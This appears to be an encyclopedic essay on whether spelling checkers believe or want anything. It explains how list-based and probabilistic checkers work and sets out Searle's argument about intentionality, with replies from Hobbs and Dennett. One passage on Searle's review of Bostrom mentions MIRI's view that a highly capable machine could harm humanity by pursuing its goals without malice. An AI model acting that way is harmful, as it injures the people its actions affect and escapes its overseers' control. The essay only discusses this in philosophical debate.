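# Does a Spelling Checker Believe or Want Anything?

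## How a spelling checker works, and what beliefs and desires are

A spelling checker is a computer program that marks the words in a text that it classes as misspelled, usually with a red underline. Researchers have published methods for checking spelling since at least 1960, and almost any software that accepts typed text now comes with a checker. People describe these programs much as they describe each other, saying that the checker "thinks" a surname is a mistake or "wants" a second "m" in "accommodate". Philosophers of mind ask whether such descriptions are ever literally true. The American philosopher John Searle answered that they are not, and in a 2014 review in the *New York Review of Books* he compared a person who corrects a spelling with a computer that marks the misspelled word in red.

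### From typed text to red mark

Most spelling checkers look up each word in a stored list. In *How to Write a Spelling Corrector* (2007), the computer scientist Peter Norvig presents a working program in about half a page of code. It replaces misspelled words, while a checker only marks them, but both look words up in the same way.

First the program splits the text into words. Norvig's code converts capitals to lowercase and treats each unbroken run of letters or digits as one word, so "I recieve letters." becomes the three strings "i", "recieve" and "letters". Next it looks up each string in a table. Norvig made his table by counting the words in a file of book excerpts and word-frequency lists, which contained 1,115,504 words, 32,192 of them distinct. A checker passes "letters", which is on any such list, and marks "recieve", which is not in the table. Norvig's function for this lookup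 is named `known`, but it only computes which strings also occur in the table.

That failed lookup is enough for a checker to underline a word. It can underline "recieve" before any part of the program has produced "receive", and a checker that offers no suggestions never produces the correct spelling.

To suggest corrections, the program builds every string that is one edit away from what the writer typed. An edit deletes a letter, swaps two neighbouring letters, replaces a letter or inserts one.

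| Edit | Variants of a word of n letters | Variants of "recieve" | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a letter | n | 7 | "recive" |
| Swap two neighbours | n − 1 | 6 | "receive" |
| Replace a letter | 26n | 182 | "relieve" |
| Insert a letter | 26(n + 1) | 208 | "recieved" |
| Total | 54n + 25 | 403 | |

The 403 strings include thirteen repeats. Replacing each letter with itself produces "recieve" seven times, which accounts for six of them. The other seven arise because doubling a letter gives the same string whether the copy goes before or after the original. Removing the repeats leaves 390 strings. (The same calculation reduces the count for the eight-letter "somthing" from 457 to 442, the number Norvig's program reports.) Nearly all of the 390 are gibberish, and the program discards every string that is not on the list. That leaves "receive", made by swapping "i" and "e", and "relieve",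 made by replacing "c" with "l".

Finally, Norvig's program ranks the candidates by frequency, putting "receive" first because it is more common than "relieve". The program would have tried two edits only if it had found no word at one edit, and for a word like "something", two edits produce 90,902 strings. If the program counted a swap as two replacements instead of one edit, "receive" would be two edits away and the program would choose "relieve".

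Word frequency alone is a crude guide because it ignores which typing errors people tend to make. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Spelling Correction and the Noisy Channel*, describe a method that accounts for both. Given a typed string x, it picks the word w with the largest P(x|w) × P(w), where P(x|w) is the probability that someone who meant w would type x, and P(w) is the probability of w itself. By Bayes' rule, this is also the most probable word given x, since P(w|x) equals that product divided by P(x), which is the same for every candidate. For the typed string "acress", they estimate P(w) from a corpus of about 404 million words and P(x|w) from counts of past typing errors. "Across" scores 2.8 billionths and "actress" 2.7, so the method wrongly picks "across". The writer had described someone as a "stellar and versatile acress", and a person reading that sentence would easily see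 that "actress" was meant.

### Where the lookup fails

A writer who types "form" for "from" gets no mark, because "form" is on the list. In the studies that Jurafsky and Martin cite, between 25% and 40% of spelling errors are of this kind. A checker can also mark a word that the writer spelled correctly. "Searle" may get a red line simply because the name isn't on the list. Ordinary words can be missing too. Norvig's table lacks "quintessential" and "auxiliary", so a checker that used it would mark both. In another test, a 100,000-word dictionary contained only 73% of the different words in a collection of web queries, and the missing words included "google" and "mallorca".

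A longer word list includes more names, but also more rare words that can hide mistakes. If "wonted" is on the list, the checker won't flag it when someone types it by mistake for "wanted". Early researchers therefore thought lists should be short, but longer ones did better in practice. Whatever the list's length, the program tests whether a string is on it, so it can accept a mistake that matches a listed word and flag a correct spelling that isn't listed.

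### Other kinds of checker

A program that corrects automatically must also decide whether to change the word or leave it alone. If it always chose the most probable candidate, it would change correct but rare words, especially names, into common ones. According to Jurafsky and Martin, more careful systems change a word only when the candidate's probability exceeds that of the typed word by a set margin. Some programs also add a word to their word list when the user rejects a correction, and phones can take names from the address book, so "Searle" may be accepted on one phone but not on another.

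A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to assign probabilities to words in context. A checker built on one can flag a word even if it is on the word list. "Thew" is an English word meaning muscular strength, so a plain lookup passes it. But in the phrase "two of thew", a model trained on word sequences scores "the" at 333 and "thew" at about 9, so the checker detects the error. Context also helps correct "acress" when it appears between "versatile" and "whose", where "actress" is well over a hundred times as probable as "across". These examples use counts of short word sequences, but a neural network trained on text can supply the probabilities instead. A checker built on such a network may have no word list, and so no step at which a word fails a lookup. Below, "spelling checker" means the list-based program unless another kind is named.

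### Aboutness and content

Suppose a human writer, Ruth, rereads a letter, notices "recieve" and retypes the word. The everyday explanation is that she believed the word was misspelled and wanted it spelled correctly. According to *Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, 2025), all such explanations are built from beliefs and motivational states such as desires, and both are needed to explain what Ruth did. If she had believed that "recieve" was correct, she would have left it, however much she cared about spelling. She would also have left it if she had been imitating a child's letter in a story, even though she believed it was wrong.

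Ruth's belief is about a word on the page. Philosophers call this property intentionality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* defines it as the power of minds and mental states to be about, represent or stand for things, properties and states of affairs. Despite the name, it has no special link with doing things on purpose. Ruth's fear that she has misspelled her aunt's surname is about the surname, so it has intentionality, although she intends nothing by being afraid. The thing thought about doesn't have to exist. Ruth can spend ten minutes hunting through a dictionary for a word that English does not contain. Franz Brentano, who brought the idea into modern philosophy in 1874, held that all mental states have intentionality and that nothing else does. If he was right, a program in which nothing has intentionality has no mental states.

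The content of a state is what it represents, usually given by a clause beginning with "that". Ruth believes *that "recieve" is misspelled*. Her brother might doubt it, and a job applicant who wrote "recieve" in a letter might fear it, so people can have different attitudes to the same content. Philosophers therefore call belief, doubt, fear and desire propositional attitudes. A proposition is roughly what a sentence expresses, regardless of its language.

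Two beliefs or desires can also be about the same thing but differ in content, so identifying that thing isn't enough to say what someone believes or wants. Suppose Ruth believes that the last word on page three is misspelled and that the word she copied from the dictionary is not. These may be the same word, if she copied it incorrectly and has forgotten where she put it. She can hold both beliefs without being irrational because their content differs. Gottlob Frege raised this puzzle in 1892 with two names for the planet Venus.

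### Belief and desire

To believe something, in the philosopher's sense, is to take it to be the case. The word doesn't imply religious conviction or doubt, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) explains that believing something doesn't require actively reflecting on it. Ruth believes that "receive" has its "e" before its "i" even while she is cooking and thinking about onions. Mandelbaum and Ballarini call this a standing belief, and call it occurrent when she is thinking about it, as she is when she stops at the misspelled word. Some writers also include tacit beliefs, such as Ruth's belief that "receive" has no "q", which she has presumably never considered but would affirm at once.

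Beliefs typically come from evidence, enter into reasoning and guide action. Ruth sees "receive" in a dictionary and comes to believe that this is the correct spelling. She infers that "recieved" is wrong, and she corrects it when she sees it. Philosophers disagree about how much of this pattern a thing must show to count as a believer, and about whether the pattern is enough.

Desire affects how a person acts, feels and thinks. If Ruth wants her letter to be free of mistakes, she will typically check it, feel uneasy at the idea of an error, keep thinking about a doubtful word in the second paragraph, and think it a good idea to read the page again. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), only the tendency to act is essential to desire on the most widely held theory. In the theory's simplest form, to want something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it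 about.

Defining a desire as a disposition to bring something about counts too many things as desires. A typist whose fingers keep producing "teh" is disposed to make "teh" appear on the screen, but she does not want it there. The usual fix is to define a desire as a disposition to take whatever actions one *believes* are likely to bring the thing about. The typist lacks this disposition, since she would not look for another way to get "teh" onto the page if the first way failed. Ruth does want a clean letter, and she would try other ways of getting one, such as a dictionary, a friend or a second reading. On this definition, nothing can have a desire unless it also has beliefs. Rival theories of desire focus instead on pleasure, the appearance of goodness, attention or learning.

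### Direction of fit

Ruth believes that her letter contains no misspellings, and she also wants it to contain none. The two states have the same content but differ in their direction of fit, which means that beliefs are meant to match the world, while desires are satisfied when the world comes to match them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* describes beliefs as true or false and desires as satisfied or unsatisfied. If "recieve" turns up in the second line, Ruth's belief was false and she needs to change her mind. Her desire is also unsatisfied, and to satisfy it she needs to correct the letter.

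In *Direction of Fit*, Kissine (2007) finds the idea of direction of fit in Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) and gives Searle most of the credit for spreading it. Searle's example is Cinderella in a shoe shop, looking for a shoe to fit her foot, whereas the prince already has the shoe and looks for a foot to fit it. Intentions have the same direction of fit as desires but are harder to satisfy. If Ruth merely wants the word corrected, a colleague can satisfy her desire by correcting it, but her intention to correct it is satisfied only if that intention causes her to do so.

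The picture is clear enough in easy cases, but Kissine objects that it relies on a metaphor, since it makes one side "responsible" for a mismatch without explaining what that means. Suppose an editor predicts that tomorrow's proofs will be free of errors, and Ruth only hopes so. The proofs arrive with "recieve" on the first page. The world matches neither the prediction nor the hope, so we need a reason to blame the editor's belief in one case and the world in the other. *A State of Besire* (2021) cites a proposal by Michael Smith that replaces the metaphor with a difference in behaviour: a belief tends to disappear when perception contradicts it, while a desire tends to persist. On seeing the proofs, the editor stops believing they are free of errors, but Ruth still wishes they were. Others prefer a normative reading, on which reasoning about what is so and reasoning about what to do have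 different proper aims.

Searle also relies on a distinction between observer-independent and observer-relative things. Something is observer-independent if it exists whatever anyone thinks about it, like the mass of a sheet of paper or the pain of a paper cut. Something is observer-relative if it exists only in relation to people who use or regard something in a certain way, like money or the correctness of a spelling.

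## Searle's argument, premise by premise

Searle applied this distinction to computers in "What Your Computer Can't Know", a review published in The New York Review of Books on 9 October 2014. He was then a professor of philosophy at the University of California, Berkeley, and had argued for more than thirty years that running a program is not enough to give a machine a mind. Quillette's *Do Androids Dream?* (2025), published after his death that September, ranks him among the leading philosophers of the English-speaking world.

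Searle was reviewing two books. In *The 4th Revolution*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi argues that information technology has changed how people understand themselves, much as Copernicus, Darwin and Freud did. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers machines that far exceed human intelligence and might destroy humanity. Searle replied that computers will not set out on their own to destroy anyone. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* quotes his reason: "the machinery has no beliefs, desires, and motivations".

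The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the safety of advanced AI, objects that Bostrom's scenario doesn't require malice, since a machine that planned well enough could harm people by pursuing its goals. Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, likewise objects that the danger lies in what a machine does, whether or not it is conscious. But if a machine can be dangerous without wanting anything, its being dangerous doesn't show that it wants anything. Floridi and Bostrom, the two authors under review, disagreed about whether machines could have mental states. Floridi wrote in a letter to The New York Review of Books that digital systems cannot think or know, and he called smart technologies "no cleverer than a toaster". Bostrom disagrees with Searle in a note to his book, saying that a superintelligent machine could have "true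 intentionality", though his argument doesn't assume it.

### The writer and the computer

Searle uses the spelling checker to argue that computers have no beliefs or desires. He contrasts it with a person who is unsure of a spelling. She wants to spell the word correctly and believes that a dictionary will help, so she looks it up. Her desire and belief together explain what she does, just as Ruth's explained why she retyped "recieve". The computer only marks in red any string that is not on its list.

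Searle then asks what facts correspond to the claims that the person and the computer want to spell correctly. For the person, the fact is her desire. The computer compares the word with a list, finds no match and displays a red mark, but it has no desire to spell correctly and no belief that the word is wrong. Searle describes this as a difference in the number of levels.

| | Person | Computer |
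|---|---|---|
| Physical level | Neurobiology | Hardware |
| Psychological level | Wanting to spell correctly, believing that a dictionary will help | None |
| Behaviour | Intentionally looking the word up | Marking the word in red |

Processes in the person's brain produce the desire and the belief, which lead her to reach for the dictionary. The computer's hardware produces the red mark with no desire or belief in between.

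Searle meant this comparison to cover every computer. A commenter in Forumite's *Searle vs Bostrom* (2022), an online discussion of the review, objected that the difference between a person and a spell-checking program does not support a conclusion about all computers. Searle could still be right about the spelling checker, even if he is wrong about other machines.

In Searle's example, the person is finding out how to spell a word, while the computer is only rejecting a string, so the two cases differ more than they need to. Suppose instead that Ruth is proofreading a page of drug names she has never seen before. She looks up each name in a pharmacist's dictionary and underlines in red any that she can't find. She follows much the same procedure as the checker and leaves the same marks, yet Searle would still say that she has beliefs and desires and that the checker has none. Ruth underlines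 a name because she believes that a name missing from the dictionary is probably misspelled. If she noticed that someone had torn out the pages for "Q", she would stop underlining names that begin with that letter. Searle's contrast therefore depends on what leads to the marks, rather than on what they look like or even whether someone consults a list.

Asking what fact corresponds to a claim helps separate what is useful to say from what is literally true. An office worker may say that the printer hates her, and her colleagues will understand that it jams whenever she is in a hurry. The remark is a useful warning about real jams, but the printer does not hate her.

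Even if the failed lookup fully explains the red mark, that alone can't be Searle's reason for denying that the spelling checker has beliefs. A complete account of the nerve cells in Ruth's brain and arm might also explain every movement of her pencil, and Searle does not conclude that she has no beliefs. He needs another reason for finding a psychological level in Ruth and none in the machine.

### The argument in four premises

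Set out in steps, Searle's argument is this:

1. A claim that something believes or wants something is literally true only if an observer-independent psychological fact corresponds to it.
2. When a person corrects a spelling, there are such facts.
3. When a computer marks a word, there are only its hardware and its behaviour.
4. A state that could not become conscious is not psychological.

Therefore the computer does not literally believe that the word is misspelled or want it spelled correctly. People who say it does are describing it as if it had a mind. In the review's words, which MIRI also quotes, designers make computers "behave as if they had certain sorts of psychology".

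This conclusion does not depend on premise 2. Searle includes that premise to show that something can pass the test in premise 1. If nobody had beliefs or desires, the spelling checker would still have none, but it would no longer differ from its user in that respect.

Premise 4 matters much more. Searle states a version of it when he writes that a machine's malicious motivation would have to be real, and that "Without consciousness, there is no possibility of its being real." He requires only that the system be *capable* of consciousness, so a person doesn't lose her beliefs whenever she stops thinking about them. His reasons for tying the mind to consciousness need a separate discussion. To apply premise 4 to the spelling checker, he must also claim that nothing in the checker could become conscious. Few people would dispute this about a program that compares strings with a list.

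Premises 1 and 4 are enough for the conclusion. If only what could become conscious is psychological, and nothing in the checker could become conscious, then the checker has no psychological states, and so it literally has no beliefs or desires. Searle's count of levels vividly illustrates the difference between the person and the machine, but the conclusion doesn't depend on whether the computer has two levels or twenty.

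Peter Levine, in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, summarises the review similarly but without counting levels. He says that animal nervous systems perform functions that algorithms can model, such as storing and retrieving data, and also produce consciousness, along with emotions such as desire and suffering. People have built machines that perform such functions but none that produce consciousness, so the machines don't want anything. Levine notes that Searle doesn't directly address the view that consciousness arises once information processing becomes complex enough. He thinks that supporters of this view need to defend it, since a mouse can feel fear and desire and his laptop apparently can't, despite all the processing it does. Even if they could defend it, they would have little reason to think that looking up a string in a table is complex enough.

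### Which facts premise 1 requires

Searle separates two meanings of "subjective" in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995). He uses them to explain how Ruth's belief can exist only in her mind and still be a fact that doesn't depend on any observer. Without this distinction, premise 1 may seem to rule out beliefs altogether. *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence, almost, but not quite [biology]* (2017), a blog post about the review, reprints the passages from the book.

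A judgment is subjective if its truth depends on someone's attitudes. "Mount Everest is more beautiful than Mount Whitney" is subjective in this sense, while "Rembrandt lived in Amsterdam during the year 1632" is objective. "Subjective" can also describe how something exists. A pain is subjective in this second sense because it exists only if someone feels it, while a mountain exists whether or not anyone perceives it. A judgment about something that exists subjectively can still be objective. If Searle has a pain in his lower back, it is an objective fact that he has it, whatever anyone else thinks.

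Like the pain, Ruth's belief that "recieve" is misspelled exists only as a state of hers, but whether she has it doesn't depend on what observers think. If her colleagues all thought she had missed the error, they would be wrong. According to premise 1, the spelling checker has a belief only if a claim about its beliefs could likewise be right or wrong regardless of what its users say.

In his letter, Floridi complained that Searle sorts everything into the relative and the absolute, although many things are relational. Whether something is food, for example, depends on both the substance and the animal that eats it, but it isn't a matter of opinion, since sand is never food. Floridi is right about food, but his example doesn't count against premise 1. Grass nourishes a cow whether or not anyone thinks it does, so this relation is observer-independent in Searle's sense. Premise 1 allows psychological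 facts to be relational, as long as they aren't observer-relative.

Someone could therefore accept premise 1 and still think that the checker has beliefs. On one common view, a state is a belief because of its causes and effects, which don't depend on how anyone describes them. Searle needs premise 4 to reject this view. Philosophers who reject premise 1 itself think that a thing has beliefs if treating it as a believer predicts its behaviour well enough.

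### Whether people have such facts

Searle says in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* that people have intrinsically intentional states, such as beliefs and desires, and he counts this among the "simple and obvious truths about the mind". He was appalled that leading authors in the field denied such things. He gives no long argument for premise 2 in the review, and few readers would ask for one. Most people think they can know that they want to spell a word correctly without inferring it from their behaviour.

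Searle's dictionary example helps his argument because using a dictionary is slow and deliberate. A person who gets up to fetch one is usually aware of wanting the right spelling and of expecting to find it there. A practised typist corrects "teh" to "the" in a fraction of a second, perhaps while thinking about the next sentence, and may not remember doing it. She seems to want correct spelling too, but may not be consciously thinking about it. Searle can reply that she could become aware of her desire if someone asked her why she made the correction. This reply again depends on premise 4, and on what it means to say that a state *could* become conscious.

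### Does premise 3 assume the conclusion?

If premise 3 means that the computer has hardware and behaviour *and nothing psychological*, the argument begs the question. Someone who thinks the checker believes "recieve" is misspelled would deny this premise, so Searle couldn't use it as a reason for her to change her mind.

Searle might mean only that we can describe everything in the computer without mentioning beliefs or desires. An opponent could accept this and add that one of the states described *is* a belief. A neuroscientist could describe Ruth's whole brain in terms of cells and chemicals, and on Searle's own view some of the processes described would cause Ruth's beliefs. So leaving beliefs out of a description doesn't show that there are none. Searle would again need premise 4 to explain why no state of the computer is a belief.

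Either way, the claim that the computer has only two levels can't support the conclusion by itself. The computer scientist Jerry Hobbs had made a similar objection in 1990, in *Matter, Levels, and Consciousness*. He was commenting on an earlier paper in which Searle attacked the common practice in cognitive science of explaining intelligent behaviour by rules that people follow but cannot become conscious of. Searle held that there are no such rules. He wrote that in a completely unconscious man there are only neurophysiological states and processes.

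Hobbs replied that this was "repetition, not argument". If only matter and conscious experience exist, it follows trivially that there are no unconscious rules between the two, and Searle didn't need the rest of his reasoning. But Hobbs found no justification in the paper for "an ontology so barren" (an ontology is an account of what exists). He thought it would also exclude geological faults, immune systems, data structures and nations, which are neither conscious experiences nor simply lumps of matter.

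This last charge is too strong. In *The Construction of Social Reality*, Searle describes a world of particles, some of which form systems. Some of these systems are alive, and some of the living ones have evolved consciousness. The book is mainly about things such as money and governments, which he thinks exist because people agree that they do. He can therefore accept that immune systems are real, organised parts of the physical world. He denies only that there is a level that is mental yet inaccessible to consciousness. Still, Hobbs is right that Searle needs to argue for this, because listing the levels he recognises doesn't show that there are no others.

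### Is the program a level of its own?

Hobbs distinguishes levels of description, which are convenient ways for people to talk about something complicated, from levels of organisation, which really exist in nature, like molecules, cells and organs. To tell which levels are real, he recommends accepting the things that our most successful theories refer to, because their existence best explains the theories' success. Some levels fail this test. He says that explanations that treated plants as if they had intentions may once have been useful in plant physiology, but the biochemical mechanisms turned out to be simple enough that scientists could do without such explanations.

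A spelling checker's program passes the test easily. Adding "quintessential" to Norvig's table, which lacks it, removes the red mark under the word. The effect is the same on a laptop, a phone or a thirty-year-old desktop computer, although their circuits differ greatly. Moving the program and its table to a new machine replaces all the hardware but leaves every mark where it was. The marks depend on which words are in the table, and on the hardware only insofar as it stores the table and runs the lookup properly.

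An engineer who knew the state of every transistor in a laptop could in principle predict that it would mark "quintessential". But she couldn't infer from this that the phone on the next desk would mark it too, or that a single change to the list would stop both from marking it. Someone who knew what was on the list could know both of these things without knowing anything about transistors. So the list explains something that the hardware of any one machine does not.

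Hobbs also rejects Searle's claim that symbolic operations have no causal powers. He agrees that they have none when someone only writes them on paper. A word list printed and left in a drawer doesn't mark any misspellings. But when a computer stores the list and runs the lookup, whether a word is on it affects what appears on the screen. Hobbs writes of programs that follow rules that "The rules really are there in the data structures", and that the rule-following is there in the procedures that work on them.

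This gives good reason to reject the claim that a computer has *only* hardware and behaviour. Searle could reply that the program exists only relative to people who interpret the circuits as running it. He says something similar in the review about a pocket calculator, arguing that its electronic states are real but its adding depends on human interpretation. If that is right, the list is not an observer-independent level. But this claim about computation is controversial and needs a defence that premise 3 doesn't provide.

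### Would a real program level be psychological?

Even if Hobbs is right that the program is real, it doesn't follow that the program has beliefs. A door lock also has a pattern between its metal and its behaviour, which is the lengths of its pins. The lock opens only if the key lifts each pin to the right height, so a locksmith who changes the pins changes which keys will open the door. The same pattern of lengths accepts the same keys whether the pins are brass or steel. The pattern is real and explains why the neighbour's key doesn't work, but nobody concludes that the lock has beliefs about the key.

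The spelling checker is more complicated than the lock, but Hobbs's test suggests a similar verdict. Talk of belief and desire doesn't seem to explain anything about the checker that the list and the lookup leave unexplained, and it seems to lead to bad predictions. If the checker believed that "Searle" was a misspelling, we might expect it to change its mind after meeting the name forty times in an essay about him, but a plain list-based checker marks it the forty-first time too. If the checker wanted the text to be free of mistakes, we might expect it to do something about "form" typed for "from", which it always passes. A user who knows how the lookup works can predict both results without mentioning beliefs or desires. Like the plant's intentions, the checker's beliefs and desires seem to be at best a convenient way of talking about a simple mechanism.

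This argument doesn't use premise 4, so it may appeal to people who don't share Searle's view of consciousness. It also applies to fewer programs than his, because it depends on how simple the lookup is. A program that changed its verdicts in response to evidence would be harder to dismiss on these grounds. That would make no difference to Searle, since such a program might be no more conscious than the list.

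Hobbs went further than Searle about symbolic rules in people. He thought one could justify saying that these rules have intrinsic intentionality, the kind of aboutness that doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. His reason was that they belong to a large system of similar rules, some deeply unconscious and others conscious and often put into words. Ruth's unconscious spelling habits might qualify, since they belong with rules she can state, such as "'i' before 'e' except after 'c'". A spelling checker's lookup doesn't belong to a system that includes conscious rules, and Hobbs doubted that any computer program he had come across was conscious. So his reasoning gives little support to the claim that the checker has beliefs.

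He added that the issue matters little in cognitive science, because intrinsic intentionality explains nothing extra. Cognitive scientists, he said, treat unconscious intentions as a stage on the way to a computational explanation, and they want to explain intentional behaviour rather than assume it. That may be a good reason for a scientist to leave the question alone, but it doesn't show whether the sentence "the checker believes that this word is misspelled" is true.

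The lock is a poor comparison in one respect. A pin of a certain length isn't about anything, whereas the entry "receive" on a word list stands for an English word, at least for the people who compiled or use the list. Searle can accept this. In his reply to Floridi's letter, he wrote that books, computers and temperature gauges contain information, but only in a derivative form that depends on conscious minds.

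## Intrinsic, derived and as-if intentionality

Searle explains what he means by a "derivative" form of information in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), where he compares three sentences about thirst. One reports a real mental state, one is a figure of speech, and one reports what some French words mean.

### Three sentences about thirst

Suppose a hiker lost on a mountain says "I am thirsty". If her sentence is true, a conscious feeling makes it true, and that feeling has intentionality because it involves a desire to drink. Searle calls this intentionality intrinsic because the state is about something in itself, regardless of how anyone uses or interprets it. The hiker wants water even if nobody ever describes her as wanting it. Searle thinks some other animals have intrinsic intentionality too, so her dog can also be thirsty.

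A gardener who hasn't watered his lawn for a week may say, "My lawn is thirsty." He would be thirsty in the lawn's situation, so he describes it as if it were thirsty, although the grass doesn't want anything. Searle calls the lawn's thirst "as-if" intentionality but warns that this is not a kind of intentionality. Calling the lawn thirsty is harmless as long as nobody takes it literally.

His remaining example is the statement that "j'ai grand soif" means "I am very thirsty" in French. Unlike the remark about the lawn, this is literally true. But the words mean this only because French speakers use them to express their thoughts. The same sounds could have meant something else or nothing. Searle calls this derived intentionality, and his other examples are maps of California and pictures of Winston Churchill. Derived intentionality depends on minds, but it is real, so a map that puts San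 Francisco south of Los Angeles is literally wrong about California.

If a description of something as having intentionality isn't literally true, it is only an as-if description. If it is literally true, the intentionality is derived when it depends on people who use or interpret the thing, as with the French sentence, and intrinsic when it doesn't, as with the hiker's thirst.

By "intrinsic", Searle means only that the intentionality is real and doesn't come from someone else's use of the thing. Some readers have misunderstood him because people often use the word to mean "not relational", as when they say that the moon has its mass intrinsically but is a satellite only in relation to the earth. Some philosophers think that what a person believes depends partly on her relations to things outside her head, and they might conclude that beliefs can't be intrinsic. Searle rejects their view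 of belief, but says his distinction doesn't depend on rejecting it. He also sees nothing mysterious about intrinsic intentionality, and one of his examples is his own desire for a cold beer.

Searle also says that his computer has a bigger memory than the one he had last year, and he expects such metaphors to die and acquire new literal meanings. This may already have happened with "memory", and it could happen with the `known` function in Norvig's program. If programmers come to use "the checker knows this word" to mean that the word is on the list, the sentence will often be literally true, but it will give no reason to think that the checker has a mental state.

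### From two classes to three

Searle had drawn a simpler distinction in 1980, when he replied to critics of his article arguing that a computer could run any program without understanding anything. One critic, the computer scientist John McCarthy, held that even thermostats have beliefs. Searle answered that McCarthy was confusing intrinsic intentionality with "observer-relative ascriptions" of intentionality, which are really ways of talking about the people who use a thing. He thought people speak of a thermostat's beliefs because they designed it to serve their purposes.

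In that reply, Searle put the German sentence "Es regnet" ("it is raining") in the same class as the thermostat, since the point he needed to make was that both lacked intrinsic intentionality. By 1992 he had separated them, holding that a sentence really does mean something, while the thermostat's "perception" of the temperature is purely as-if.

The philosopher John Haugeland, another of the commentators, distinguished "original" from "derivative" intentionality. Many philosophers now use "original" for what Searle calls "intrinsic", but Searle and Haugeland disagreed about what makes intentionality original. As Searle understood him, Haugeland thought that a system has original intentionality when its activity with meaningful states is rich enough. Searle objected that his car engine has no intentionality even though it is "active" in many rich ways, in the only sense an observer could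 give the word, while a human infant has intentionality despite doing much less.

Their disagreement matters for spelling checkers because a more advanced one might use context and learn from its mistakes as well as consult a list. If original intentionality depends on how rich a program's activity is, adding more abilities might eventually produce it. Searle thinks it would not, however many were added.

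### The parts of the spelling case

Suppose Ruth types "recieve", sees a red line under it and says, "It thinks I made a mistake." She looks at the word and agrees. Each of Searle's three notions applies to some part of this example.

| Part of the case | Kind of intentionality | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The entry "receive" in the word list | Derived | It stands for an English word because people compiled and use the list that way |
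| The red mark under "recieve" | Derived | Designers and users treat such marks as signs of a likely misspelling |
| The thinking in "It thinks I made a mistake" | As-if | The checker has no mental state that would make this literally true |
| Ruth's belief that "recieve" is misspelled | Intrinsic | It is about the word whether or not anyone interprets her as believing it |

Ruth's remark is an English sentence, so her words have derived intentionality, as the French sentence does. Only the thinking she attributes to the checker is as-if.

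A mark with derived intentionality can be mistaken even if nothing in the checker is. A red line under the correctly spelled name "Searle" is a false alarm because users take it to mean that the word is probably misspelled. If the manual defined a red line as meaning only "not on the list", the same line would be accurate. People can settle by agreement which of these the line means.

### Why a derived belief is not an as-if belief

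When someone says that a chess computer "wants to take the bishop", the wanting is as-if by Searle's 1992 definitions. If the screen shows a move in chess notation, the notation has derived meaning, since chess players use it to stand for moves. But no player or programmer has used anything to give the computer a desire. The programmer may never have imagined this position, and if she is playing against the computer, she probably hopes it won't take her bishop. The example comes from a set of university course notes, SIUE's *Searle*, which instead says that the computer has at most a derivative intentionality that depends on its programmer's. It is easy to reduce Searle's three notions to two in this way, by treating everything that isn't intrinsic as derived.

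This mistake would undermine Searle's conclusion about the spelling checker. Derived intentionality is real, so if the checker had a derived belief that "recieve" is misspelled, it would really have a belief, though one that depended on people. Searle says it has none. He can still accept that the list and the red mark have meaning, because something can have meaning without having beliefs. A printed dictionary contains thousands of correct statements about spelling, but it doesn't believe any of them, and people can't make it believe them by agreeing to treat its entries as statements.

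The opposite mistake is to treat derived intentionality as only a figure of speech. It seems plain that a dictionary that gave "recieve" would literally contain an error. Teachers and publishers need dictionaries to be literally right, and they can check whether they are. If derived intentionality were only figurative, the entry "receive" would be about an English word only in the sense in which a lawn is thirsty, and "recieve" would not literally be an error.

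### Would everything have a mind?

Searle argues that denying any real difference between having beliefs and desires and behaving as if one had them leads to absurdity. In his example, a dropped stone falls a distance of ½gt² in t seconds, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. We can describe the stone as wanting to reach the centre of the earth and following this formula to get there.

The argument runs as follows:

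1. Everything follows laws of nature, so everything behaves with some regularity.
2. Anything that behaves with some regularity behaves as if it were following a rule or trying to do something.
3. If there is no difference between as-if and intrinsic intentionality, anything that behaves in this way really has intentionality.
4. Therefore, if there is no such difference, everything has intentionality.

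Searle thinks this conclusion is absurd, so there must be a difference. He adds a less fanciful case from a 1988 article in a pharmacology journal, which describes the gut as a "highly intelligent organ" that can make decisions. The gut does respond to the amount and composition of the food inside it. But Searle doubts that anyone really thinks this "gut brain" is no different in principle from the brain in a person's head.

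The argument succeeds against anyone who thinks every as-if description is literally true, but few people think that. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued with Searle about these questions for decades, holds that a thing has beliefs and desires if treating it as a rational agent predicts its behaviour well. He doesn't attribute beliefs and desires to everything we could describe this way. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, but we would learn nothing new about the lectern. Likewise, all we need to know about the stone is the formula for falling bodies. In *Review of Searle, The Rediscovery of the Mind*, Dennett (1993) complains that he had composed and answered a version of Searle's argument a dozen years earlier.

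So there must be some difference between a stone and a person, but the argument doesn't show that it is the one Searle describes. Dennett's difference is a matter of degree, because a description can be more or less useful, while Searle's is not. Searle admits he doesn't know what to say about grasshoppers and fleas, but he thinks these hard cases don't blur the distinction.

Dennett challenges Searle's distinction between intrinsic and as-if intentionality with an example. Suppose scientists find that one state of a spider's nervous system tracks where a fly is in the web, while two others track the best and second-best routes to it. It would be natural to say that these states represent the fly and the routes. On Searle's view, this is literally true only if spiders are conscious, and scientists don't know whether they are. Dennett finds it odd that they would have to settle this before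 they knew whether their description was literal or figurative. His example shows that Searle's distinction can be hard to apply and may be of little use to someone studying spiders. It doesn't show that the distinction is unreal, since a question can have an answer that nobody knows how to find.

### The coin detector that moves to Panama

In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, a chapter first published in 1987, Dennett (1988) attacks the idea that people have original intentionality. He compares it to Aristotle's description of God as the Unmoved Mover, because it makes people "Unmeant Meaners", who give meaning to other things without getting their own from anywhere. His first thought experiment concerns a machine much simpler than a spelling checker.

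An American drinks machine contains a device that accepts quarters, the US 25-cent coin. When someone inserts a quarter, the device enters a state that Dennett calls Q, which we might take to mean "this is a US quarter". Sometimes a worthless metal disc puts it into state Q, and we say the device has made a mistake. But the disc affects the device just as a quarter does, by the same laws of physics. Dennett says only the intentions of the people who design, own and use the machine make this a mistake. If they had wanted to detect those discs, accepting one would have been a success.

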